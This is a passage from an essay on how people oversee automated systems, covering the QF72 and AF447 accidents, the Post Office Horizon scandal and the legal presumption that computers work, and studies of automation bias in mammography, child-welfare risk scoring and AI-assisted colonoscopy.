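Eight months after the Qantas accident, another A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and all 228 people aboard died. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the speeds no longer agreed. The flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. This completely surprised the crew. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed,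 slowed down and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The crews of Flight 72 and Flight 447 both heard stall warnings and didn't act on them. This was right on Flight 72, where the computers took control from a pilot who understood that his aircraft was not stalling. It was fatal on Flight 447, where the computers gave control to pilots who did not understand that their aircraft was. The two accidents therefore don't give pilots a simple rule about whether to believe the alarm. Sullivan had better evidence than the French crew. His stall warnings stopped almost as soon as they began and alternated with overspeed warnings, and two other sources of airspeed were steady. The French crew's airspeed readings had failed together because the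 same ice affected the probes.

### What the protections prevent

The function that pitched Flight 72 down exists to prevent the kind of stall that destroyed Flight 447. It might have saved Flight 447, but the computers had disabled it, with good reason, because they no longer had reliable airspeed data.

According to the ATSB, A330s and the closely related A340s flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009 with very few accidents or serious incidents. Flight 72 is the only known case in that period of this flaw causing a dive. The certification rules allowed a hazardous failure at most about once in 10 million flight hours, and the ATSB considered the flaw to be within that limit. But one event is too few to confirm this. If the true rate were exactly once in 10 million hours, about three such dives would be expected in 28 million hours, but there would be a 23% chance of seeing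 one or none.

The stalls that the protections prevented are harder to count than the dives they caused, because the flights that avoided a stall landed normally. The safety record of these aircraft also reflects better engines, training and maintenance, so it does not prove that the protections save lives. But they would be worthwhile even if they rarely did. Preventing just one crash of a full airliner in those 28 million hours would have saved some 300 lives, and nobody died in the one accident they caused.

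Airbus has since redesigned the filter so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it. This rules out the same accident, but not one caused by another flaw that nobody has thought of. The engineers who designed the original software in the early 1990s used peer review, a safety assessment, simulations and tests, none of which revealed the problem. The ATSB notes that no test programme can try every pattern of inputs to such a complex system. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying about 240 km north-west of Perth pitched up without a command because of a different software flaw, in a data unit from another manufacturer.

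### After the landing

Sullivan kept flying for eight years. According to RNZ's *Captain Kevin Sullivan* (2019), he stopped when he realised that the trauma of the flight would always remain. The Telegraph's *Pilot Tells of Moment 'Psycho' Flight Computer Made Plane Nosedive 1,000 Feet* quotes him as saying that the worst thing that can happen in an aeroplane is "when you are not in control".

One man's account can't show how often overseers suffer lasting harm after a machine fails, or how much of his trauma came from the loss of control. He was also responsible for a cabin full of injured people and spent most of an hour expecting another dive. Someone who went through severe turbulence with as many injuries might have been affected in much the same way. A questionnaire about fear of computers would not separate these causes.

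The investigators could explain why the computers lowered the nose, but not what had set off the fault in unit 1, which might have helped him to know. They considered most of the possible triggers unlikely, and they had too little evidence to tell whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck one of the unit's chips. The unit worked normally after a restart, and extensive tests found nothing wrong with it.

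Illawarra Mercury's *The untold story of QF72* says that automation has made flying safer, and reports that Sullivan still fears more of it. Both views can be reasonable. A passenger choosing a flight should go by the accident rate, which is very low. Sullivan also knows what it is like to be in charge during a rare failure. A lower accident rate would mean fewer pilots go through that, but it would not make the experience any easier for those who do.

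## Subpostmasters and the Horizon computer system

After Flight 72 dived, independent investigators used data from an onboard recorder to establish that Captain Sullivan had not caused the dive. The people who ran Britain's post offices had no such help when their accounting system went wrong. The Post Office began installing the system, called Horizon and supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office demanded these sums from its subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run branches, often alongside a shop. Prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, took about 1,000 people to court. Only 50 to 60 avoided conviction and about 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

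### Balancing the accounts

Subpostmasters and their assistants entered each transaction, such as a stamp sale, pension payment or bank deposit, at a Horizon terminal. The system used these entries to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the actual cash and stock and entered the result. If the count was lower than the calculated figure, the screen showed a shortfall.

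A subpostmaster could count her cash, but she could not tell from the count whether the figure Horizon had calculated was right. To check that, she needed a full record of what the system had processed. She could print reports of recent transactions, but Fujitsu held the detailed audit data and supplied it to the Post Office, not to her. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office denied this for years.

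She could not leave the shortfall unresolved while she looked for the cause. From 2005, for all but small sums, the screen let her either pay at once or "settle centrally", which recorded the sum as a debt to the Post Office. The screen had no button for disputing the figure, so she had to call a helpline to do that.

The standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error" and for losses caused by their assistants. In practice, the Post Office treated unexplained shortfalls as such losses. Alan Bates and 554 others, most of them former subpostmasters, eventually sued the Post Office. In March 2019 the High Court held that the Post Office had to prove that a shortfall was a genuine loss, but by then subpostmasters had been paying for shortfalls for almost 20 years.

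The helpline rarely found a fault in the software. Many subpostmasters later testified that its staff told them nobody else was having such problems. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he defended himself without a lawyer and lost in 2007. Challenging the Post Office left him bankrupt, according to Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal*.

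### How £8,000 became £32,000

Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, went through the system's faults one by one. One is named after Dalmellington in Scotland, where in October 2015 a subpostmaster took £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a part-time branch she also ran. Someone at the receiving branch had to scan the barcode on the cash pouch and press Enter to accept the money. The acceptance screen should then have closed, but it stayed open. The user pressed Enter again, and each press recorded another £8,000.

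Suppose that the receiving branch already had £1,000 in cash:

| | Cash according to Horizon | Cash in the branch |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the delivery** | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| **Enter pressed once** | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| **Enter pressed twice** | £17,000 | £9,000 |
| **Enter pressed three times** | £25,000 | £9,000 |
| **Enter pressed four times** | £33,000 | £9,000 |

When the subpostmaster counts £9,000, Horizon subtracts it from £33,000 and shows a shortfall of £24,000. If she cannot pay, she has to settle centrally. Unless somebody corrects the accounts, the Post Office then demands £24,000 from her, even though neither she nor the Post Office has lost any money.

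This was one of the easier faults to find, because the system had printed several receipts for the same pouch and the main branch's accounts showed only £8,000 leaving. Fujitsu then looked back over five years and found 112 duplicated pouches at 88 branches. 108 of the duplicates had already led to a correction. The Post Office could fairly say that its staff usually caught this error, but the fault had recurred for five years before anyone traced its cause, and the 96% correction rate covers only the duplicates that Fujitsu could identify afterwards.

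Another fault, the "receipts and payments mismatch", was harder to see from the branch. Fraser's (2019) *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* lists it first. It affected about 60 branches in 2010. If a subpostmaster cancelled at a particular point while dealing with a discrepancy, the discrepancy disappeared from her screen but remained in the Post Office's central records. She would think her accounts balanced until somebody asked her for the money.

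Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. He called the version of Horizon in use until 2010 "not remotely robust", and found the version in use since 2017 far more reliable. His judgment did not establish the cause of every claimant's shortfall. Some surely came from mistakes at the counter and a few from theft, but a shortfall looked the same on the screen whatever its cause.

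### Paying, hiding and self-doubt

Many subpostmasters used savings, borrowed from relatives or remortgaged their homes to pay the shortfalls. Jo Hamilton, who ran a shop and post office in a Hampshire village, said that a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office deducted money from her pay and she remortgaged her house, but new shortfalls appeared. She eventually signed accounts that showed cash she did not have.

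A subpostmaster could have an honest reason to declare the amount of cash Horizon showed instead of the amount she had. If she reported a shortfall she couldn't afford to pay, she risked losing her branch, her livelihood and often her home above the shop. Declaring the expected amount let her open the next morning and hope the error would be found. But a knowingly false entry can be a crime in itself, so a person who had taken nothing could become guilty of false accounting because of a shortfall that did not exist. Prosecutors could then point to the false figures as a sign that she had something to hide.

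Subpostmasters who paid for shortfalls or hid them also made Horizon look more reliable than it was. When a subpostmaster paid £2,000 from her savings, her accounts balanced and the system appeared to have worked. Entering false cash figures also left no discrepancy for anyone to investigate. In both cases, subpostmasters who feared the consequences removed evidence that could have helped others.

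Many subpostmasters doubted themselves rather than the computer, which may have been reasonable given what they were told. Suppose that a subpostmaster at first considers a software fault and her own mistake equally likely, and the helpline falsely tells her that no other branch has the problem. She thinks that if the software were faulty, there would be only a one-in-20 chance that no other branch had complained. If the mistake were hers, she would expect no other complaints. The probability she gives to a software fault should then fall from 50% to about 5%.

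The operators of the pasteurising plant could turn off an automatic pump when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A subpostmaster had no manual alternative to Horizon, and the longer the shortfalls continued, the more evidence she seemed to have that she was incompetent. A subpostmaster who had kept accurate paper accounts for years had better reason to doubt this, but Horizon was unfamiliar to her, and everyone she could ask told her it worked.

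The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, began hearing evidence in 2022 and published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes harm ranging from having to pay a small sum to going to prison. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The inquiry's report also identifies 13 suicides that may be connected with Horizon. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* names Martin Griffiths, who took his own life in 2013, aged 59, after being falsely accused of stealing £100,000.

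About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation, but the inquiry's witnesses were not a random sample of them, so these numbers do not give a rate. They also include only what people were willing to tell a public inquiry. No one can fully separate the distress of being contradicted by a computer from the effects of debt, prosecution and local gossip, since even a subpostmaster who was certain of her arithmetic could lose her house.

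Subpostmasters' fear has continued after the accusations ended. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that a 2024 law had quashed 611 convictions and that compensation had reached about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026. But 174 people had not answered letters from the Ministry of Justice about whether to quash their convictions. Neil Hudgell, a lawyer for claimants, thought many were unable to deal with the letters because of trauma, fear and mistrust. Some may have moved or died.

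### The presumption that the computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which was another obstacle for a subpostmaster who denied the debt in court. If the defence can show that the computer may not have been working properly, the side relying on it has to prove that it was.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer document in court to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change in the Commission's consultation. The consultation came before Horizon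 reached the branches, so its argument doesn't show that the Post Office was planning to use the change to protect a faulty system.

The main argument for the presumption is practical: computers produce evidence in a huge number of cases, and most of it is accurate and undisputed. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) warns that section 69, if restored unchanged, could now cover text messages, emails and social media posts. Prosecutors in routine driving cases might need a witness to vouch for each device, even when nobody has questioned it.

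The old rule was also easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted evidence from a store detective, who was not a computer expert, that a shop's tills had been working. A Fujitsu or Post Office witness could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon, and the court might still not have known whether the system was reliable.

Critics reply that the presumption wrongly assumes that users can normally see a computer error, or that the error normally comes from what they typed. Subpostmasters could not see the receipts and payments mismatch, and at Dalmellington the repeated keystrokes did harm only because the screen had failed to close.

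To rebut the presumption, a defendant needs evidence that the software may have been faulty, but her accuser often holds that evidence. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers asked for Horizon data and hired an expert, but he could examine only part of the system's records. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

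Access to the records can change the outcome of a prosecution. *‘Computer is always right law’ must be urgently reviewed*, from BCS, the British professional body for IT, describes the prosecution of nurses whom a hospital accused of falsifying patient records. Their trial collapsed in 2014 when the discrepancies in the records turned out to come from a database problem.

In a press release, the UK government blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It points out that changing the presumption that computer systems are reliable would not stop people from misleading a court, though it might help defendants to question computer evidence. But the presumption made the failures to disclose more damaging. It gives prosecutors less reason to look at a system's fault records, which they would at least have to do if they had to show that the system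 was reliable. Defendants may not know what to ask for.

The government invited evidence on reform in January 2025. It suggested limiting any new rule to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding evidence that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. It also suggested excluding breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser uses software to calculate its result. A better test might be how much of the case depends on the computer's output. In many Horizon cases, the shortfall the system calculated was the only evidence that any money was missing.

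In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew that amendment and in March offered a narrower one, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, on 10 March, after talks with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister on stricter practice in France, Germany and India, and added that criminal justice there had not ground to a halt.

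The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. In September 2026, almost 17 months after the deadline for responses, the government's page on the call for evidence still listed a summary of them as forthcoming. It is unclear how far the new procedural rules have progressed, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

### What managers and prosecutors could have checked

Like the subpostmaster, Post Office managers and prosecutors were overseers of Horizon. Managers decided whether to trust its figures or the person using it, and prosecutors decided whether those figures justified a charge. They could get data that the subpostmaster couldn't, had months rather than minutes to check it, and could pay for experts. Given what was at stake, those who trusted Horizon without checking were complacent.

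Post Office managers could have started by checking the branch's audit data. At Dalmellington, it would have shown several entries for the same pouch. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu covered only a limited number of requests for such data each year, which gave managers a financial reason not to ask. They could also have searched Fujitsu's fault records for similar problems, or counted how many branches had reported unexplained shortfalls to the helpline.

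None of these checks could have proved every subpostmaster innocent, because a search can miss a bug. So investigators also needed evidence of theft, such as unexplained bank deposits or spending. The Post Office's investigator found no such evidence against Jo Hamilton, but the Post Office charged her with theft anyway. It dropped that charge when she admitted false accounting and agreed to repay the money.

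A good overall record could not show whether a particular subpostmaster was guilty. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, which makes 144,000 balances a year. A system that got 99.95% of them right would still get 72 wrong each year. About 1,000 prosecutions over 15 years is about 67 a year, so false shortfalls could account for all of them. This calculation does not estimate how often Horizon failed, but it shows that a manager could truthfully call the system highly reliable and still be wrong about most of the people he accused.

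Managers also had reason to fear checking Horizon. In 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager, wrote an internal report giving reasons to trust the system. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose an independent review in court, and that if it showed any doubt about Horizon, it would have to halt all its prosecutions. Yet those prosecutions were the strongest reason for a review. Each guilty plea also seemed to confirm that the system worked, even when the defendant had pleaded guilty to avoid a more serious charge.

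In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Sir Wyn Williams speaks of "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon". That describes the managers who believed in the system. But according to City AM, Williams also found that Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs and that Post Office officials at least should have known. A manager who vouches for a machine he knows is faulty is deceiving others, and better information about its error rate would not change what he does. The police are still investigating who did this. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that by May 2026 officers had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028.

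### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blaming a person for an automated system's failure can protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. This can happen by accident or by design. The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France 447.

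Much of Elish's idea fits the subpostmasters. They worked at the terminal where the fault appeared, they could not correct the software, and their punishment protected Horizon's reputation. Their contract also assigned the loss to them in advance. The idea explains why better training at the counter would not have solved the problem, since a subpostmaster who pressed every key correctly could still have faced a demand for money.

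The comparison with an accident is less exact, because no loss had occurred at Dalmellington. Horizon had created both the apparent loss and the evidence against the person who had to pay for it. At Three Mile Island a reactor was damaged, and Air France 447 crashed, so investigators had to divide responsibility for a real disaster.

Being the person closest to the machine does not fully explain who gets blamed. Sullivan was at the controls when his aircraft dived, but the investigators, who worked for neither Qantas nor Airbus, did not blame him. The Post Office, by contrast, said the subpostmasters had stolen from it, investigated and usually prosecuted them itself, and controlled access to the data that might have cleared them.

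According to Lord Beamish in Parallel Parliament, the Post Office has also opposed the first appeal over Capture, a branch accounting program that preceded Horizon and ran from floppy disks. He said that when campaigners first raised the problem, the Post Office told them it held no information about Capture. The woman whose conviction is being appealed has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

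## Radiologists and child-welfare screeners contradicted by a program

The subpostmasters had neither the data to check Horizon nor a practical way to reject its figures. Radiologists who read mammograms with a program's help have both, as do call screeners who use a risk score at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. They see the program's result alongside the X-ray or the family's records and can overrule it, though the screeners sometimes need a supervisor's approval. But they don't know the right answer when they decide. A radiologist may learn it from a biopsy, or when a cancer appears a year later. A screener must predict what will happen to a child, and even a very good screener will sometimes be wrong.

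### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a rating supposedly from an AI system, though the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

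AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion correct** | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| **Suggestion wrong** | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the program's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings. This fits the pasteurising-plant experiments, in which operators handed control to the machine when they trusted it more than themselves.

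The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion at all. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment with brain scans, had nine readers look at 20 cases both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the inexperienced readers clearly did worse with a false AI finding than without AI.

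### The Swedish screening trial

In the MASAI trial, Swedish radiologists used a real AI system on real patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results for 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, the AI system gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

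*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The final results also include interval cancers, which screening missed and were found before the next round or within two years. These occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, works out to about 80.5% with AI (6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55)) and about 74% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without causing more false alarms among healthy women.

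The drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20%, and it narrowly did, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

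### Why both results can be true

Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the program is wrong, while MASAI measured the overall result of using a program that is usually right. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would rate 70% of images correctly on her own, and with a program she does as well as the inexperienced group in the experiment. If the program is right 70% of the time, as in the experiment's second set, her accuracy falls to about 62%. If it is right 95% of the time, her accuracy rises to about 77%, though she still misrates four out of five of the images the program gets wrong. In this example, the program helps her only if it is right more than about 84% of the time.

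The tasks differed too. A BI-RADS rating requires a choice among several categories, and a radiologist who is unsure between two neighbouring ones may sensibly follow the suggestion. In screening, the main decision is whether to call the woman back. Researchers also include many cancers in their test sets to avoid needing thousands of images. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used one cancer for every healthy case to study the effect of high prevalence itself. In MASAI, fewer than one woman in 100 had a cancer.

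MASAI does not show that its radiologists were free of automation bias. If a radiologist missed a cancer because it had a low score, the cancer would appear in the results only as one more interval cancer, and the trial's overall result could still be favorable. Such cases probably exist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. In MASAI, only one radiologist read each mammogram that scored below 10, so no colleague could catch a mistake. If automation bias harmed any women in the trial, they were probably in this group.

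### A risk score with a fault in it

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates risk scores from official records. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again. The tool converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child in the family. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

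De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a fault discovered after the tool had been in use for some time. The program sometimes failed to retrieve information about a family's past and entered zeros instead. Most of the scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far too low or too high. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the original and recalculated scores.

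The researchers first checked whether the screeners had paid attention to the tool, and found that they had. The screeners still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose a different mix of families. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases.

Yet the screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When an investigation should have been mandatory, they were about equally likely to open one whatever score the screen showed, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

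Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear effect only among the highest displayed scores. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They resisted the mistaken marks more, but still investigated most of these families. Screeners probably see leaving a child in danger as the worst mistake, which would make them readier to correct a score that is too low, though a needless investigation is also serious for the family. In another study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, Maryland judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but followed some that were too lenient. People may correct mainly the errors they most want to avoid.

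The screeners' agreement with the corrected score doesn't prove that they were right, because that score is only a better prediction. The outcomes of the investigations give some support. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers who visited the family opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for other investigated families in that range. This evidence is not fully independent, because a family's history could have influenced both the corrected score and the social worker. But the social workers, unlike the screeners, had also met the family.

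### What the screeners knew

De-Arteaga and colleagues do not claim that the screeners discovered the fault, and the screeners may never have suspected one. But they could look up the same records as the program, so they could see a parent's history even when the program had counted it as zero. They also knew what the caller had said, which the score did not include, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work with the tool already in place would do as well, much as Bainbridge worried about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

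The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed the information it used, a screener might have noticed that a parent's history was missing. Or she might have accepted the list as a summary and stopped reading the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possible. In this case an unexplained number may have been safer than a convincing explanation, because it left screeners with a reason to read the records.

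In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed workers at a child-welfare agency. The workers relied less on the program when they knew things about a family that it could not take into account, and when they felt that its prediction did not match the decision they had to make. For example, a score for the risk that a child will later be removed from home is not much help in deciding whether the child is safe tonight. The workers also compared the program's abilities with their own, and felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it.

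That pressure makes it harder to tell how much the Allegheny screeners trusted the score. Some may have accepted it to avoid asking a supervisor, or because they feared being the one who had said no if a child was later hurt. Rejecting a score doesn't prove distrust either. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a screener may consider it accurate and still decide something else matters more in a particular case.

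### What jurors think of an override

Radiologists have a more specific fear of being sued over a finding that they missed and the program caught. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They judged radiologists who had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some jurors heard nothing about AI, while others heard that an AI system had or had not found what the radiologist missed.

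Jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable if the AI had found an abnormality she missed, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* They judged her less harshly if they also heard how often the AI was wrong. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that a radiologist who agreed with the AI was less likely to be held liable than one who disagreed with it.

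Suppose the program flags 100 brain scans that look normal to a radiologist, and two of these patients have a bleed. If she overrides every flag, she is right 98 times and spares those patients further tests. None of them will sue, so a jury will only hear about the other two, and in both cases there will be a record that the program found the bleed. To that jury, she will seem to have ignored a correct warning. Telling jurors the program's error rate helps her because they learn about the 98 cases they would otherwise not hear of.

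This gives radiologists an incentive to order more tests, but not always to defer to the program. If the program finds nothing and the radiologist sees something suspicious, she can report it without much risk of this kind of lawsuit. The main danger to patients is that radiologists will stop rejecting false alarms, so a program meant to reduce unnecessary tests leads to more of them.

A later experiment tested whether it matters if a radiologist reads a scan without AI first. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version she had read the scan once, with AI, and in the other she had read it without AI and then again with it. Nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared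 with 53% when she read it twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that the study did not examine why. The jurors may have taken the second reading as a sign of diligence.

Mock jurors judge a short written case without hearing expert witnesses or seeing the patient in court, so these percentages do not predict real verdicts. Neither experiment tested whether radiologists change their decisions out of fear of a jury. But a radiologist who heard about the results would have good reason to hesitate before dismissing a flag.

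### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

Doctors look for adenomas during a colonoscopy because these growths can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In several randomised trials, programs that mark possible growths on the screen raised this rate. In one of these trials, which Sánchez reviews, the rate was 54.8% with the program and 40.4% without.

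*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had become used to an AI program performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the program at the end of 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the program was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days when the program was off. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

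The result does not prove that AI destroys doctors' skills, although many reports treated it as proof. The study could not randomise the order of the two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with high detection rates beforehand also had the largest declines, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce.

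On days when the program was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before it was introduced, though that difference was not statistically significant. Both rates may have fallen because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, with no change in the doctors' skill. Alternatively, the doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, and the program made up for only half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this second explanation. If using the program does make doctors worse on days without it, earlier trials that compared days with and without the program will have exaggerated its benefit.

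Even if the decline is real, it may be a lapse of attention rather than "deskilling". A skill built over 28 years seems unlikely to fade in three months. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less carefully when there is no box, and that lapse could end just as quickly as it started. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

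Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urging caution about blaming AI alone. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argued in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), that doctors may reasonably practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and attend to other parts of the examination instead. They thought this would be unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. They proposed regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

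A later Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a program, then with one, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
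|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group from the first period to the last. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is precise enough to make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely.

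Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the program, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. A three-year Japanese study, the subject of the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also found no decline in performance when doctors worked without AI, but doctors can improve a good deal in three years for other reasons.

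### Committing to a judgement first

If seeing the machine's answer first makes people search less or doubt themselves, an obvious remedy is to have them record their own answer before seeing it. This keeps their errors more independent of the machine's, which makes a disagreement informative.

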